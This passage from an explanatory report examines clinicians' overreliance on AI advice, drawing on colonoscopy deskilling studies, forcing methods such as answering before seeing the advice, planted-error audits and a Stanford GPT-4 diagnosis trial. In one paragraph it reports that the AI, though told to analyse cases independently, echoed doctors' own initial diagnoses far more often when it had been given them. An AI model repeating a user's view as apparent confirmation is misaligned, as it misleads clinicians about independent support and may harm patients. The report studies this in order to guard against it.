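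Doctors' attitudes to AI made no clear difference to how often they gave the drug in the first experiment. By contrast, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, found that attitudes influence whether clinicians accept AI advice. If the result with the invented drug holds more widely, a survey of enthusiasm for AI would not identify the staff most likely to follow AI's mistakes. Vinas told Digital Health Insights that training in critical thinking might help, since it has reduced causal illusions elsewhere, but these experiments did not test it.

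### Colonoscopy and lost skill

Staff who rely on a tool may also get worse at working without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software to detect polyps (growths in the bowel). The software was then on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared how often 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma (a polyp that can become cancerous) or a cancer.

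| | Three months before AI | Three months after, AI off | Three months after, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found an adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without AI, detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who get used to the software become less focused and motivated when it is off. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using such software.

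But nobody assigned patients at random to the periods before and after the launch. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed almost twice as many colonoscopies after the launch, so the endoscopists may have seen different patients or had less time for each. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change.

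The last column of the table shows that the endoscopists found slightly fewer adenomas with the software on than they had before it arrived, although the difference could be due to chance. If they had lost only their unaided skill, they should have found at least as many. If the difference is real, either the software made them less attentive even while it was running, or something else had changed. A comparison group working without the software during the same months could have helped to settle this.

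A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
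| Inexperienced (7 people) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6 people) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

For experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio comparing the last period with the first was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A small loss is therefore possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 looks unlikely, allowing for the different measures. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Polish endoscopists were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If the loss is temporary, the risk is greatest where a tool is available only some of the time, as it often is in a pilot.

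Training with AI could benefit learners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025) followed only six endoscopists, but found that those who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures.

### Judging the case before seeing the advice

The best-known way to limit overreliance is to make people think before they accept a recommendation, using methods researchers call cognitive forcing functions. Examples include asking for the user's own answer first, delaying the advice, and showing it only on request. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca and colleagues, found that these methods reduced overreliance significantly more than simple explanations did. As an earlier section described, explanations can make people accept more wrong advice.

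*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a Stanford-led trial that tested whether the order of judgement matters. It asked 70 US physicians to work through up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's diagnoses first. The other answered first, then pasted the case and their answer into the system and could revise the answer. The AI also produced a table showing where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis.

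| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor without AI | 75% | – |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

Doctors did better with the AI whether they used it first or second. The 3-point difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, but the AI-first group scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which was statistically significant.

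The trial can't show which order protects better against the AI's mistakes, because it had no planted errors and did not report how often each group followed wrong advice. Its result seems to favour showing the AI's answer first, but the AI was better than the unaided doctors, so anything that made them follow it more would tend to raise their scores. The evidence on deference favours showing the AI's answer later. A researcher quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that both laypeople and physicians deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation first.

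The AI's advice sometimes made doctors' answers worse, even when they had first answered without seeing it. After doctors saw the AI's analysis, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The trial also found an unexpected problem with asking the doctor first. Although the researchers had told the AI to analyse each case independently, in a sample of cases its list included all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, but only 3% of the time when it hadn't. A doctor may take the repetition of her own diagnoses as confirmation, even though the AI has added little. A hospital can avoid this by running the AI on the case notes alone and hiding the result until the doctor has answered.

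### Delays and required reasons

A delay gives people time to form their own view but doesn't ensure that they do. A 30-second wait before each of 1,000 recommendations would add more than eight hours. Delaying only the 100 riskiest would add 50 minutes. The evidence here supports forcing methods as a group but doesn't show how much a delay contributes by itself.

Hospitals often require staff to give a reason for overriding advice but usually not for accepting it, which makes accepting it easier. To limit overreliance, a form would have to ask for a reason for accepting advice too, at least in high-risk cases. Staff may still fill in the form without thinking, as some prescribers in Leuven seem to have done when they overrode drug alerts.

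### Showing advice only where the tool is strong

An organisation could also withhold advice in cases where the tool tends to be wrong. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about an experiment with 227 radiologists. AI assistance worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI advice made radiologists perform worse. Like the fact-checking researchers in an earlier section, Rajpurkar proposed letting the AI handle the cases it is confident about. In the other cases, clinicians would see its advice only when they are unsure.

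In the earlier example of a tool that was much weaker on unusual cases, a professional gained 70 correct decisions by relying on her own judgment for those cases. If the tool made no recommendation on them, she would gain the same 70 without having to know its record on each kind of case, but the organisation would need to know that record.

However, withholding advice can mislead users. The breast-screening readers missed more cancers when the AI had not marked them. A tool that withholds advice should therefore display "no advice for this case" so that users don't mistake the missing advice for an all-clear.

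The same idea could apply to people. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving trainees and early-career endoscopists priority for the software, since only the inexperienced group found more polyps with it. But in the mammogram experiment, inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to err when the suggestion was wrong, so the staff who gain most from a tool may also need the most protection from its errors.

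### Planting known errors

An organisation can measure vigilance by inserting recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many of these errors staff catch. Both the mammogram experiment and the Pakistani trial used this method, and they show that planted errors can expose overreliance. Neither tested whether participants became more careful afterwards, so they don't show whether planting errors regularly reduces overreliance.

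A test that plants many errors could overestimate how many rare ones staff would catch in daily work, because frequent errors give them good reason to stay alert. In the mammogram experiment, for example, 12 of the 40 later suggestions were wrong. A test should also include findings that the tool fails to flag.

If 20 employees each receive five planted errors, the organisation can estimate the group's catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. Five errors are too few to judge an individual, because someone who catches 80% of errors in the long run will miss at least two of five about a quarter of the time.

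Planted errors could also revive resistance. If a tool makes 20 real errors in 1,000 cases and the organisation adds 20 more, the tool looks twice as unreliable to staff. Participants in the admissions experiment mostly abandoned the model after seeing its errors. Telling staff straight after each test that the error was planted might prevent this, though none of these studies tried it. In medicine, using old cases is safer because a missed error can't affect a patient's care.

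### The cost of making people think

*To Trust or to Think* found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. The forcing methods were also much more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may not be the ones who most need help.

The methods also take time. In the Stanford trial, answering first took 57 seconds longer per case than seeing the AI first, though this difference could be due to chance. It rose to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions. All six were in the answer-first group, and some had skipped pasting in their own answers. At these rates, a doctor with 40 such cases a day would spend an extra 38 to 61 minutes on them. Staff who already see a tool as extra work could reasonably object.

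The doctors in the same trial didn't seem to mind. In both groups, at least 95% enjoyed working with the tool and said they would use it in their daily job. But they were paid volunteers with an hour set aside, so busy staff may be less patient.

Everett and colleagues also compare their results with an earlier trial that used the same cases, in which doctors scored 76% with ordinary GPT-4 and 74% without it. The customised version may therefore have helped doctors accept more good advice while still asking some of them to think first. However, doctors in the later trial were more familiar with AI. The preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), reports that 8% of them had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

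In routine care at Penda Health, clinicians enter a diagnosis before they see an alert about it, which takes no extra time. Penda combined this first judgement with adoption measures, apparently without intending it as a forcing method. It didn't compare this with a version that gave the advice first, so nobody knows how much the first judgement contributed to the fall in unresolved red alerts.

An experiment with health workers in Nigeria suggests that committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice may do little to limit overreliance. The workers wrote a full care plan before they received the AI's feedback, yet they were barely better than chance at choosing which recommendations to follow. Their plan gave them something to compare with the advice, but they still needed a way to tell which was right.
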